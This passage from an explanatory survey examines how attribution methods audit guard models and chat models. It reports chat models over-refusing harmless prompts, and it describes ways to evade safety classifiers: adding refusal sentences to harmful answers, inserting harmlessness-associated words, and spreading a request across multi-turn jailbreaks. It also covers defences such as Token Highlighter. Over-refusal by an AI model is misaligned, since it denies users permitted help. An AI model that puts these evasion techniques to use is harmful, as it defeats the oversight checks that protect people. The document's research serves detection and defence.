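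Shire and Kim say they have not shown the same reliance in their two transformer detectors, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and DeBERTa. The linear detector and DistilBERT each flagged 46% of the harmless prompts from public collections, and DeBERTa flagged 31%, but similar error rates don't establish that the errors have the same cause.

DeBERTa's errors seem to depend on format as well as vocabulary. It flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained phrases such as "act as a", and 25% of the rest. When Shire and Kim wrapped harmless prompts in JSON, a data format that programs use to exchange text, it flagged 72% of them, though it had flagged 38% of the larger set from which most or all of them came. JSON adds punctuation and a field name but no request, so an auditor who looked only for suspicious words would miss this cue.

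### Counting trigger words and revealing prompts piece by piece

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran NotInject on guard models that judge harmful content in general. They also introduced their own, LLaDA-Guard, which is based on a language model trained to fill in masked words. It computes how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and compares the two:

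score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

The aim is to make the verdict depend on the whole text, not just a few trigger words. The table shows how many of the 113 harmless prompts in each group the models flagged.

| Guard model | 1 trigger word | 2 trigger words | 3 trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 (1.77%) | 6 (5.31%) | 12 (10.62%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 (0.88%) | 4 (3.54%) |
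| WildGuard | 1 (0.88%) | 1 (0.88%) | 3 (2.65%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 (2.65%) |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These rates are far below ProtectAI v2's, so the problem is much smaller for these guard models than for the older injection detectors. Only Granite's increase is large enough to be convincing, and the change in topics could explain part of it. Lek and colleagues interpret the increases as sensitivity to the number of trigger words, but to test that, they would need to add trigger words to the same prompt one at a time.

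They came closer to such a test by revealing XSTest prompts from left to right, 10% at a time, and recording each model's score. The scores of existing guard models often jumped when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's rose more gradually.

These jumps are a kind of attribution. The change at each step is what the new words contribute given everything before them, and the changes add up to the difference between the full prompt and an empty one. Unlike SHAP, this method adds words in only one order, so in the two-cue filter whichever cue came first would get all the credit.

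A jump in the score can also be reasonable. "How do I kill" is worrying until the words "a Python process" appear, so a good guard model might raise its score and then lower it again by the end of the prompt, when it gives the verdict that affects users.

Lek and colleagues also tested whether attention identifies the words that matter. They chose words in unsafe prompts either by attention or by masking each word in turn and measuring the change in LLaDA-Guard's score. LLaDA-Guard then replaced the chosen words with safer ones. The table shows the share of prompts that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard classified as safe after the replacement.

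| How the words were chosen | Smallest number of replacements allowed | Largest number allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard's attention | 14.1% | 48.1% |
| LLaDA-Guard's attention | 21.3% | 53.0% |
| Masking words in LLaDA-Guard | 37.6% | 60.7% |

Of these three ways to choose words, using Qwen3Guard's own attention was the least effective at changing Qwen3Guard's classification. The comparison didn't include randomly chosen words, so it doesn't show whether attention was better than chance. But it is a good reason not to trust attention maps of guard models, including ones like the map of "ignore".

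### Using attributions to write new test prompts

Chat models can also overreact to single words and refuse harmless requests. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, used attributions to look for such words in 25 models, and then wrote new test prompts around them:

1. They recorded which of 30,000 prompts a chat model refused and trained a DeBERTa classifier to predict its refusals.
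2. They applied Integrated Gradients to this stand-in and picked the three highest-scoring tokens in each prompt that it expected the chat model to refuse.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new, harmless prompt based on the old prompt and those tokens.
4. They kept the new prompt if the stand-in predicted a refusal, and then measured how often the real chat model refused the prompts they had kept.

This produced 450,000 prompts, of which 30,000 made at least five models refuse.

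In the second step, Pu and colleagues adjusted the scores for word frequency:

adjusted score = Integrated Gradients score / frequency^β

Frequency here means how common the token is in English, and they set β to 1. The purpose was to push down common words such as "the". An example with invented numbers shows what else it does:

| Token | Integrated Gradients | Uses per million words | Adjusted score |
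|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.30 | 50,000 | 0.000006 |
| steal | 0.40 | 20 | 0.02 |
| ians | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

"Steal" contributes 40 times as much to the predicted refusal as "ians", but "ians" gets the higher adjusted score because it is much rarer. The adjusted scores no longer satisfy completeness. They mix influence with rarity, and rarity can easily dominate because word frequencies vary by factors of thousands. To address a similar problem, *TAME* compared tokens only with others that were about equally predictable, which separates influence from rarity.

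The fragment "ians" was among the top tokens for several Qwen and Gemma models. Pu and colleagues suggest that models in the same family inherited such triggers from their safety training. The fragment may rank high because of the adjustment, or because of the endings of group names in the training prompts, some of which came from a hate speech dataset. The stand-ins also all started from the same encoder and were trained on prompts from the same two datasets, which could make different chat models appear to share triggers.

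None of this affects the refusal rates, because Pu and colleagues measured them on the real chat models. Gemma models refused prompts meant to be harmless most often, and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models refused them least often. If the prompts are harmless, these refusals are errors even if Integrated Gradients picked the wrong words. But the refusals don't confirm the attributions, because GPT-4o-mini also had the original prompt and may have kept a sensitive topic from it in the new one. Replacing only the suspected words in the new prompts would show whether those words caused the refusals.

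### Scoring every word and testing the scores

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) did make such replacements in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They studied eight chat models with up to 27 billion parameters and gave words a "fear" score computed without gradients.

They first added a harm word such as "bomb" or a neutral word such as "garden" to the end of the same prompt. They recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer and subtracted one set from the other. Averaging these differences over 96 prompts and 24 word pairs gave a direction, μ. Pushing the activations along μ made all eight models refuse more, which is evidence that the direction affects behaviour rather than only correlating with it.

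They then added each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that their main model, Qwen3.5-4B, tended to refuse. A word's score is the average of

(h(prompt + word) − h(prompt)) · μ / ‖μ‖

where h is the vector of activations, expressed in standard deviations. The other seven models got their own scores from eight prompts each. Sexual terms and slurs scored highest, while words such as "poetic" and "whimsical" scored lowest and made refusals less likely. Words that the researchers had expected to reassure the model, such as "educational" and "professional", did not reduce refusals.

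To test the scores, Zhang and colleagues added 40 words with scores from across the range to the end of new prompts. The highest-scoring words raised the refusal rate by 32 to 71 percentage points more than the lowest-scoring ones, depending on the model. The rank correlation between a word's score and its effect ranged from 0.54 to 0.96. This confirms that the scores predict a word's effect in that position. The refusals may not be mistakes, though, because the added word can change the request. In a related test with ten high-scoring words, the model treated the added word as part of the request in 98.6% of refusals.

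Replacing words avoids this problem if the meaning stays the same. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that most of the models refused and replaced the highest-scoring word in each with a harmless synonym. As a control, they replaced a word with a score near zero.

| Replacement | Fall in refusal rate across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word, by the synonym with the lowest score | 5 to 29 points |
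| Highest-scoring word, by a random harmless synonym | 4 to 24 points |
| Word with a score near zero, by a synonym | 1 to 5 points |

The scores helped to find the word to replace, but helped little in choosing a synonym. The difference in score between a word and its replacement barely predicted how much the refusal rate would fall in a given prompt (correlations between −0.05 and 0.16).

The synonyms did not always preserve the request's meaning. Two language models that had not helped write them judged that only 33% and 53% of the score-guided replacements did so, compared with at least 81% of the controls. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the replacements that both judges accepted, refusals still fell by 5 to 20 points, while the controls changed them by at most 4. So the refusing models react to individual words, although the 5 to 29 points in the table somewhat overstate the effect.

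A fixed score per word also leaves out context. "Bomb" ranked higher than 97% of words when Zhang and colleagues added it to prompts that the model tended to refuse, but higher than only 70% when they added it to prompts that the model normally answered. The activations clearly separated harmless from harmful XSTest prompts, even though "kill" was the top word in both. A single score for "kill" can't capture that difference, because the word's effect depends on the rest of the prompt.

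Zhang and colleagues also checked whether attention would have revealed the same words. In Qwen3.5-4B it would not have, because harm words got no more attention than their neutral counterparts. No measure of attention predicted the change in refusals well, either. The extra push towards refusal came mostly from later feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

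## Refusal sentences that make guard models miss harmful answers

Some guard models call a whole harmful answer harmless when someone adds a sentence declining the request. The trigger words in the previous section had the opposite effect, making detectors and chat models react to harm that wasn't there. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found this refusal shortcut without scoring any words, by counting labels in the training data, adding refusals to harmful answers, and then switching off parts of the guard models.

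### Auditing the training data

Two public training sets for guard models, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, record both whether an answer is harmful and whether it refuses the request. Feng and colleagues counted the combinations among answers to harmful prompts:

| Labels | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| No refusal, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
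| No refusal, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled harmless. A model that labeled every refusal harmless and every other answer harmful would correctly classify 18,992 of the 21,286 answers (89%), and 93% of those in GR-Train. So a model can get most of these training examples right without learning what makes an answer harmful.

The labels are reasonable, since an answer that only refuses does no harm. But the data may contain few harmful answers that include a refusal sentence. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) report that they made most of the answers in WildGuardMix by sending each prompt to several language models with an instruction to refuse or to comply. They then had GPT-4 label the results. Under the prompt in their appendix, GPT-4 judges harmfulness only for answers that don't refuse. If they used that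 prompt for the training data, no refusal could have received the label "harmful".

However, the audit only counts labels, and Rao and colleagues treat an answer that first refuses and then complies as compliance. Some of the 8,341 harmful answers may therefore contain refusal sentences. Searching the texts for common refusal phrases would show how many do.

In *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a RoBERTa classifier on 28,194 chatbot answers. They report that 82% of the non-toxic answers in their data contained "I cannot" and 81% contained "I'm sorry". How useful these phrases are as cues also depends on how often they appear in toxic answers. If 80% of the toxic answers also contained "I cannot", the phrase would be almost useless for predicting the label.

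Both of these audits looked at a feature that the researchers already had in mind. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, instead ranked all the words in guard models' training prompts by local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y))

Here w is a word and y is a label. The score is high when the word is common and makes the label more likely. The counts above provide an example if we treat "refusal" as a word. In WildGuardMix, half of the answers are refusals, all of them harmless, and 61% of all answers are harmless. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.50 · log(1 / 0.61) ≈ 0.25. A word that occurred in 1% of answers, all of them harmless, would score 0.005. The ranking therefore favours common cues and can place rare ones low, even if they predict the label perfectly.

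In WildGuard's training prompts, the five strongest signs of harmlessness were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". Harmless prompts were typically questions, and harmful ones tended to be commands. Tasawong and colleagues added up to 100 words associated with harmlessness to 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard accepted 20 of these prompts, and another guard model, NemoGuard, accepted 135. Without the extra words, they would have accepted about 5 and 40, judging by their recall on the same benchmark.

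The effect on WildGuard was thus small, even though the words came from the top of the list. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), a paper on models that approve or block the actions of AI agents, makes the general point that features that predict labels create opportunities for shortcuts. It argues that to show a model has taken a shortcut, a tester must change the feature while preserving the information that matters for safety.

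### Adding refusals to harmful answers

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) put an apologetic refusal in front of an answer and asked 11 general-purpose language models, acting as safety judges, whether the original or the altered version was safer, or whether they were equal. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for the altered version was nearly total, at 97 on a scale from −100 to 100. Command R preferred the original, with a score of −49.

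These scores exaggerate the practical problem, because a judge may recognise that both versions are harmful and use the refusal to break the tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also compared answers from two different models. Adding the refusal to only one model's answers changed GPT-4 Turbo's win rates by 15 percentage points.

Guard models usually judge one answer at a time, so they don't have to choose between equally rated answers. Feng and colleagues tested nine of them on 282 harmful answers from WildGuard's test set, putting one of three refusals in front of each answer. As a control, they did the same with three other sentences: an announcement that the requested information follows, a remark that the topic involves safety, and an unrelated fact. The rest of each answer is unchanged and still harmful, so the correct verdict stays the same.

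In the table, an answer counts as flipped if the guard model originally caught it and at least one of the three added sentences made the model classify it as harmless. The percentages are shares of all harmful answers, including those the model originally missed. The last column is recall (the share of harmful answers the model catches) minus the refusal flips.

| Guard model | Recall | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control sentence | Recall if any of the refusals may be added |
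|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% | 29.66% |
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% | 52.40% |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% | 59.57% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% | 46.09% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% | 56.03% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% | 67.73% |
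| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% | 75.18% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% | 65.71% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4 billion | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% | 59.96% |

WildGuard caught 67.38% of the unaltered harmful answers, but only 29.66% when an attacker could add whichever of three refusals worked. The refusals flipped 37.72% of all the answers, which is 56% of those WildGuard had caught. Having three attempts hardly helped, because the most effective refusal alone also flipped 37.72%. The control sentences flipped only 0.71%, so extra text at the start of an answer can't explain the result.

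For the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, refusals flipped the verdict on only about 2 percentage points more answers than the control sentences did, or roughly six of 282. But one of the control sentences may not be neutral. The remark about safety accounted for all of the larger Qwen3Guard's control flips, and the other two sentences caused almost none. Qwen3Guard may react to a cautious tone in general, in which case the gap between the two columns understates how much it relies on the shortcut.

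Refusals also made guard models miss harmful answers when placed in the middle or at the end. On 394 harmful answers from another dataset, AEGIS2.0, adding a refusal at the end flipped WildGuard's verdict on 59.39% of them and the smaller Llama Guard 3's on 39.09%. Feng and colleagues tested the control sentences only at the start, so some of these flips may come from adding any sentence in the middle or at the end.

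WildGuard seems to react to more than one particular word in a refusal. When Feng and colleagues built up a refusal piece by piece, the flip rate rose from 4.63% for the shortest version to 9.96% and then 21.35% for the complete sentence. An apology alone flipped 7.12%, and the apology and complete refusal together flipped 37.72%, more than the sum of their separate rates. Flip rates don't have to add up even if the effects on the logit do, because a verdict changes only when the score crosses the threshold. Still, a test that removed one word at a time could easily make this cue look weak.

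### Does the training data explain the differences?

WildGuard and the two GuardReasoner models, whose training data Feng and colleagues audited, have three of the four highest flip rates. The two Nemotron models, both trained on AEGIS2.0 or data derived from it, have the lowest. For Nemotron Safety Guard, the flip rate was only slightly higher with refusals than with control sentences (5.57% against 5.28%).

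*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) adds 5,200 synthetic answers to its data that avoid harmful requests in different ways. Some refuse directly, while others offer a different kind of help, explain the possible consequences or steer the conversation to a safer topic. Ghosh and colleagues also treat refusals as harmless, so a refusal is still a sign of harmlessness. But a model trained on this data sees many harmless answers that don't simply refuse, which may make the refusal sentence a less useful cue.

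This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the guard models differ in more than their data. For example, WildGuard is based on a Mistral model, while Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model. Size seems to matter too, since the smaller version was usually more affected in all three families that had two sizes. A direct test would train the same model twice, once on WildGuardMix unchanged and once with harmful answers that contain refusal sentences.

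More varied data may also protect against one shortcut but not another. Tasawong and colleagues credit NemoGuard to the same paper as the AEGIS2.0 dataset, yet words associated with harmlessness affected NemoGuard much more than they affected WildGuard.

### Masking parts of the guard models

Feng and colleagues then looked for the parts of each guard model that carry the shortcut. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a switch for every attention head and every neuron in the feed-forward layers. The switches divide the network into a part to keep and a part to remove, and training minimises

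10 · (error of the kept part on correct verdicts) + (error of the removed part on flipped verdicts) + 10 · (share of components removed)

The kept part learns to behave like the original guard model on normal examples, while the removed part learns to reproduce the mistake. The last term keeps the removed part small. For most of the models, the training examples included 300 cases where an opening refusal had flipped the verdict, and 150 ordinary answers, half of them refusals. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so its correct and flipped verdicts both came from answers with an added refusal.

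Switching off these parts lowered the average share of flipped answers across seven guard models from 16.39% to 3.44%. The average excludes the Nemotron models because they had little to correct. WildGuard's share fell from 37.72% to 2.85%, and its recall on unaltered answers rose from 67.38% to 71.99%. It would therefore catch 69.14% of harmful answers (71.99% minus 2.85%) even if an attacker could add any of the three refusals.

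The switches were trained only on refusals at the start of answers, but the average flip rate also fell from 7.66% to 2.28% for refusals in the middle and from 12.17% to 2.82% for refusals at the end. On BeaverTails, a dataset not used in training, it fell from 17.00% to 4.00%. This suggests that a refusal affects the verdict through some of the same components wherever it appears.

This is causal evidence because Feng and colleagues changed the network and observed different verdicts. However, recall on unaltered answers rose for six of the seven models, which suggests that masking made them more likely to label any answer harmful. That tendency would also make their verdicts harder to flip, which weakens the evidence. The published figures imply that precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, fell from about 87% to 81% for WildGuard and from about 70% to 56% for the smaller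 Llama Guard 3.

One useful comparison would be to lower the original model's threshold until its recall matches the masked model's, then count the flips again. Another would be to switch off the same number of randomly chosen components, a control that Feng and colleagues don't report.

Switching off both neurons and attention heads worked far better than switching off either alone. Switching off only neurons removed all of WildGuard's flips at the start of answers, but its recall fell to 30.14%, so it caught hardly more harmful answers than the original model did under attack. Switching off only attention heads preserved recall but left 16.01% of the answers flipped.

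Tasawong and colleagues found it harder to reduce keyword reliance in WildGuard. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys its meaning but keeps its keywords, and subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. At full strength, correcting for words associated with harm raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for words associated with harmlessness raised recall but lowered precision. Both kinds of words evidently also helped the model reach correct verdicts.

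Masking identifies parts of the network, not words in the text. It also requires examples where the model relies on the shortcut, so an auditor must already know the cue to use masking.

### What heatmaps could have shown

Feng and colleagues didn't test any attribution method on the input text, so what follows is reasoning from how these methods work.

A heatmap can't highlight a refusal that isn't in the answer, just as it couldn't highlight a missing hospital tag in the X-ray experiments. Even perfectly faithful heatmaps of a thousand correctly flagged answers without refusals could not show that adding a one-sentence refusal would reverse the verdict. The problem is more serious here because answers that combine a refusal with harmful content look rare in the training data.

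Heatmaps of genuine refusals wouldn't help much either. They might well highlight the refusal sentence as the reason for the verdict "harmless", which would be both faithful and sensible. A guard model that takes the whole answer into account and one that ignores everything after the refusal could produce the same heatmap.

The two models differ on answers that contain both a refusal and harmful content. For these answers, a signed attribution might show the refusal pushing the output strongly towards "harmless". Suppose a harmful answer opens with a neutral sentence, and the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe" is 3. Replacing that sentence with a refusal of the same length lowers the difference to −1. If Integrated Gradients uses the neutral version as its baseline, all the other words score zero because they are identical in both versions. By completeness, the scores of the refusal's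 words must add up to −4.

But the auditor could get the −4 without gradients, by running the model on both versions and subtracting. An auditor would also choose this baseline only if they already suspected the refusal. With an all-zero baseline, the method divides a different total among all the words, and the refusal's share is hard to predict. The gradient's length might draw attention to the refusal, but it wouldn't show that the sentence was making the model miss the harm.

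WildGuard writes whether the prompt is harmful, then whether the answer is a refusal, and finally whether the answer is harmful. Each verdict becomes part of the input for the next. If the model has judged the answer a refusal, an attribution for the final verdict might give most of the credit to that refusal verdict and little to the sentence in the answer that led to it. The auditor would then need a second attribution, for the refusal verdict.

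Changes in the refusal verdict can't account for every change in the harm verdict. When an added refusal flipped WildGuard's harm verdict, its refusal verdict also changed from "not a refusal" to "refusal" in only 61.6% of cases. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the figure was 18.6%. An auditor who explained only the refusal verdict would therefore miss much of the effect.

Attributions would be most useful on harmful answers that a guard model has missed. WildGuard missed 92 of the 282 unaltered answers in its own test set. If some of those 92 contain refusals or warnings, adding up each phrase's signed scores across all of them could reveal the cue to an auditor. Scoring whole sentences would probably work better than scoring single words, because the complete refusal had a much stronger effect than its parts.

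Cheng and colleagues did something similar for one answer, about how to reach the dark web. They removed one block of text at a time and measured the change in the classifier's logits. Removing the sentence that explained how to get access changed the logits most, while removing "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" changed them little. But they had already trained this classifier to depend less on such phrases. They show no matching scores for an ordinary classifier, so we can't tell from this example whether their method would have detected the shortcut.

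The training data of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard is unpublished, so outsiders can't audit it. They can still collect harmful answers that these models miss, look for phrases that push the score towards "harmless", and add those phrases to answers that the models catch.

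## Locating the evidence in multi-turn jailbreak conversations

An auditor can test whether a classifier relies on a refusal sentence by adding it to an answer or removing it, but many jailbreaks contain no single passage to test this way. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. The first might ask a chatbot about the history of a poison, the next how investigators identified it in a famous case, and the last for more detail on the second step. The last message contains no harmful word and is dangerous only because of the messages before it.

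### Innocent turns in harmful conversations

Most safety classifiers judge one turn at a time and can't use the conversation history, according to *Conf-Guard* (2026). Giving them the whole history helps, but they can still miss most harmful tasks. In *AgentHazard* (2026), which splits harmful tasks for computer-use agents into steps, no guard model flagged more than 5% of the first steps. When all the steps were joined, Llama Guard 3 flagged the most, at 27%, while three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%.

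Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, ran Llama Guard 3 on successful Crescendo attacks, which escalate gradually from harmless questions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. Llama Guard 3 got 14% to 19%, compared with 50% for guessing, so it usually gave the attacks lower harm scores than ordinary conversations. However, it received only the user's messages, and the harmful content in these attacks tends to appear in the chatbot's answers.

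The chat models under attack combine information across turns. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, looked for a direction in the activations of three chat models that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. The separation was clearest when the models processed the whole conversation and generally weaker when they processed only the latest message. An explanation that covers only the latest message would therefore leave out much of the evidence.

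The chatbot's own answers cause a further problem, because an early message may shape one answer, which then shapes the next. In an example from *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), an airline's AI agent promised a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The promise depended on a health reason the customer had given earlier, but a single attribution over the whole transcript pointed to a message that confirmed the cancellation and had nothing to do with insurance.

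Tang and colleagues then traced such statements back one turn at a time. On one of their two datasets, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on average for two attention-based methods. A method that only compares the wording of turns also improved, from 40% to 77%. Much of the gain therefore came from tracing turn by turn rather than from the quality of the scores. The conversations were from ordinary service interactions, and language models had written the answer key.

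### Labels from replayed conversations

In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan present MTAG-Bench, a collection of 4,167 conversations for testing whether a method can find the user's turns and passages that led to an unsafe answer. The evidence labels come from experiments:

1. A chat model answers a series of user messages, and a second model, the judge, gives each answer an unsafe score.
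2. The researchers select user turns near the first unsafe answer, along with earlier turns that may have contributed.
3. They replace one turn or one passage with neutral text. A whole turn might become a request to summarise the discussion, and a passage might become "the general topic being discussed".
4. They replay the conversation with the user's other messages unchanged. The chat model writes its answers again and the judge scores them.

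The label depends on how far the unsafe score falls:

Δ = unsafe score before the replacement − unsafe score after it

A fall in the score of at least 0.40 counts as strong evidence, and a fall of 0.25 to 0.40 as weak evidence. For example, if replacing a passage lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, the fall (Δ) is 0.6 and the passage gets a strong label. Control passages count as negative examples if the score changes by less than 0.15 in either direction. The researchers discard any trial in which the chat model doesn't first reproduce the original conversation exactly, because random variation could otherwise look like an effect of the replacement.

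These labels measure reliance in the interventional sense, but replacing one passage at a time can miss redundant evidence. Of the 1,217 unsafe conversations in the main part of the benchmark, 579 had no passage whose replacement lowered the score enough. Redundancy may explain some of these cases, but many may not have been unsafe. Two people read the test conversations, and both confirmed the unsafe outcome in 84% of those with strong evidence but only 42% of those without supported passages.

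### Gradient scores against the replay results

Subramanian and colleagues trained an encoder called MTAG-Probe on these labels and compared it with gradient×input and Integrated Gradients. They applied the gradient methods to the average log-likelihood of the chat model's first unsafe answer and used the positive scores to rank the user's earlier turns and passages. Integrated Gradients used a zero baseline and 32 steps.

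| Method | Turns: average precision | Turns: top-ranked turn is evidence | Passages: average precision | Passages: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 91.5 | 83.5% | 98.8 | 94.4 |
| Gradient×input | 83.1 | 71.6% | 85.0 | 51.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 76.0 | 49.5% | 82.5 | 53.3 |

In the passage results, Integrated Gradients had an average precision of 82.5, about what a random ranking would score. To compute average precision, one goes down the ranking, notes the share of correct items so far each time a correct item appears, and averages these shares. The items here are characters, and 82.4% of the scored characters belong to evidence. A random ranking would therefore have about 82.4% correct characters at any point, and an average precision of about 82.4.

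AUROC doesn't have this problem, because random guessing scores 50 no matter how much of the text is evidence. The two gradient methods scored 51.7 and 53.3, so they barely separated evidence from other text.

The chance level for ranking turns is probably high too. In one of the benchmark's two sources, the researchers considered at most four candidate turns per conversation, and test conversations with labelled turns have about two evidence turns each. Randomly ranking four turns, two of which are evidence, gives an expected average precision of 68. The actual chance level depends on how many turns each ranking covered, but the scores of 76.0 and 83.1 are less impressive than they seem.

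### Differences between the gradients and the labels

The comparison provides little evidence about gradients of a safety classifier, because the researchers explained the attacked chat model's answer, not a classifier's verdict. They also explained the likelihood of the unsafe answer alone, so a word that merely sets the topic can get a high score. It would be better to explain the difference between the log-likelihoods of the unsafe answer and a refusal, as with the difference between a guard model's two logits.

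The gradients also treat the chatbot's earlier answers as fixed, while the replays regenerate them. Suppose the user's second message leads the chatbot to write a paragraph that makes the harmful fifth answer possible. The gradient for the fifth answer may be large at that paragraph and small at the second message. In a replay, replacing the second message also changes the paragraph, so the message's measured effect includes its effect through the paragraph. The gradients could therefore score low on the benchmark even if they correctly measure the second message's effect with the earlier answers held fixed.

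Subramanian and colleagues add that gradients can diverge from the replay results when an effect is spread over a passage or the model saturates. Integrated Gradients may also have suffered from the unnatural inputs between a zero baseline and the real text. The ranking method could matter too, since the chance level for passages suggests that they pooled characters from all conversations into one ranking. If they didn't rescale the scores first, conversations with large gradients would fill the top of the ranking regardless of which words mattered within each conversation.

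MTAG-Probe had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of label the benchmark uses. That may not be the main reason for its lead in identifying turns. In a separate comparison on 250 conversations, the researchers prompted the judge model to name the evidence turns, and its average precision was 93.1, against 92.7 for MTAG-Probe. But the judge model had also scored the replays, so it may have applied the same standard of harm in both tasks. It also named evidence in 94.7% of the conversations that had none, compared with 28.7% for MTAG-Probe.

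The gradient comparison is small. Only 146 test conversations had a stored unsafe answer to explain, and the average precision figures come from 86 of these for turns and 99 for passages. The comparison also leaves out the gradient's length, which was far better at locating planted tokens in BERT than either method tested here.

### Deleting the evidence from conversations that guard models flag

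Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether the words that MTAG-Probe selects matter to guard models. They took 8,057 harmful conversations from Husieva and Alvarez's study, deleted the 15% of user words with the highest MTAG-Probe scores, and ran Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma again. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random words or words chosen using a list of risky terms. The table shows how often the verdict changed from unsafe to safe.

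| Guard model | Conversations originally flagged | MTAG-Probe's words | Random words | Risky-word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 926 | 50.6% | 17.7% | 7.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 1,029 | 28.7% | 15.2% | 7.0% |

Deleting 20% of the words raised the figures for MTAG-Probe to 60.8% and 34.7%. The verdicts depend much more on these words than on random ones. But the test covers only the small share of harmful conversations that each guard model flagged, and the two models flagged only 255 conversations in common.

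The risky-word list did worse than random deletion, but this doesn't show that the guard models don't rely on keywords. Every method had to delete 15% of the words, and many conversations probably contained too few listed terms to reach that number. The researchers broke ties by position, so the remaining deletions probably fell on the opening turns, where attackers tend to be most careful.

As in the masking test on LEG, a verdict may change simply because deleting the evidence removed the harm. MTAG-Probe is a separate model that doesn't use the guard models' weights or gradients, so its highlights are good guesses about what matters to those models but don't explain how they work. The evaluation lacks a comparison with the guard models' own gradients. An auditor could compute the gradients of the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, delete the top 15% of words, and see whether this changes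 more verdicts than deleting the words MTAG-Probe chose.

A similar test on MTAG-Probe's own verdicts suggests that finding the right turns matters more than finding the right words within them. The researchers deleted 15% of the user's words in several ways:

| Words deleted | Verdicts changed to safe |
|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe's choice | 48.4% |
| Random passages within the turns MTAG-Probe chose | 44.0% |
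| Words from turns chosen by masking one turn at a time | 36.8% |
| Random words | 11.2% |
| Words from the last user message | 2.2% |

Masking one turn at a time needs no gradients or extra training. The benchmark's conversations have about nine user turns on average, so masking takes about nine extra runs for each. An auditor could start with this method, although it will miss turns that repeat each other. MTAG-Probe wrongly marked evidence in 42% of 587 harmless conversations that the researchers had designed to sound risky.

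### Token Highlighter

Gradients have had more practical success in a defence for single prompts. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, start from the observation that jailbroken chat models often begin by agreeing to help. They measure how strongly each token of a prompt affects the probability of such an opening:

influence of token i = ‖∇ᵢ log P(y | x)‖

Here x is the prompt and y is the fixed sentence "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." This is the plain-gradient attribution applied to the chat model's willingness to help. The defence multiplies the embeddings of the highest-scoring quarter of tokens by 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for Llama 2. The chat model then answers the altered prompt.

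Hu and colleagues tested both chat models, which are now old and have 7 billion parameters each, against six kinds of jailbreak, and included a control that shrinks randomly chosen tokens. Their win rate in the table is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to ordinary questions over an older model's.

| Chat model | Defence | Successful attacks | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | None | 73.0% | 77.2% |
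| Vicuna | Token Highlighter | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Vicuna | Random tokens | 55.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 2 | None | 11.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 2 | Token Highlighter | 1.8% | 74.7% |
| Llama 2 | Random tokens | 3.0% | 77.5% |

On Vicuna, Token Highlighter prevented 81% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while shrinking random tokens prevented 25%. On Llama 2, the figures were 84% and 74%, so the choice of tokens made little difference. Other researchers applied similar scores to different attacks. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) uses the same formula to find answers that an attacker planted in retrieved documents, and *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) uses gradient lengths to find and suppress prompt injections in images.

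### Useful defences and faithful explanations

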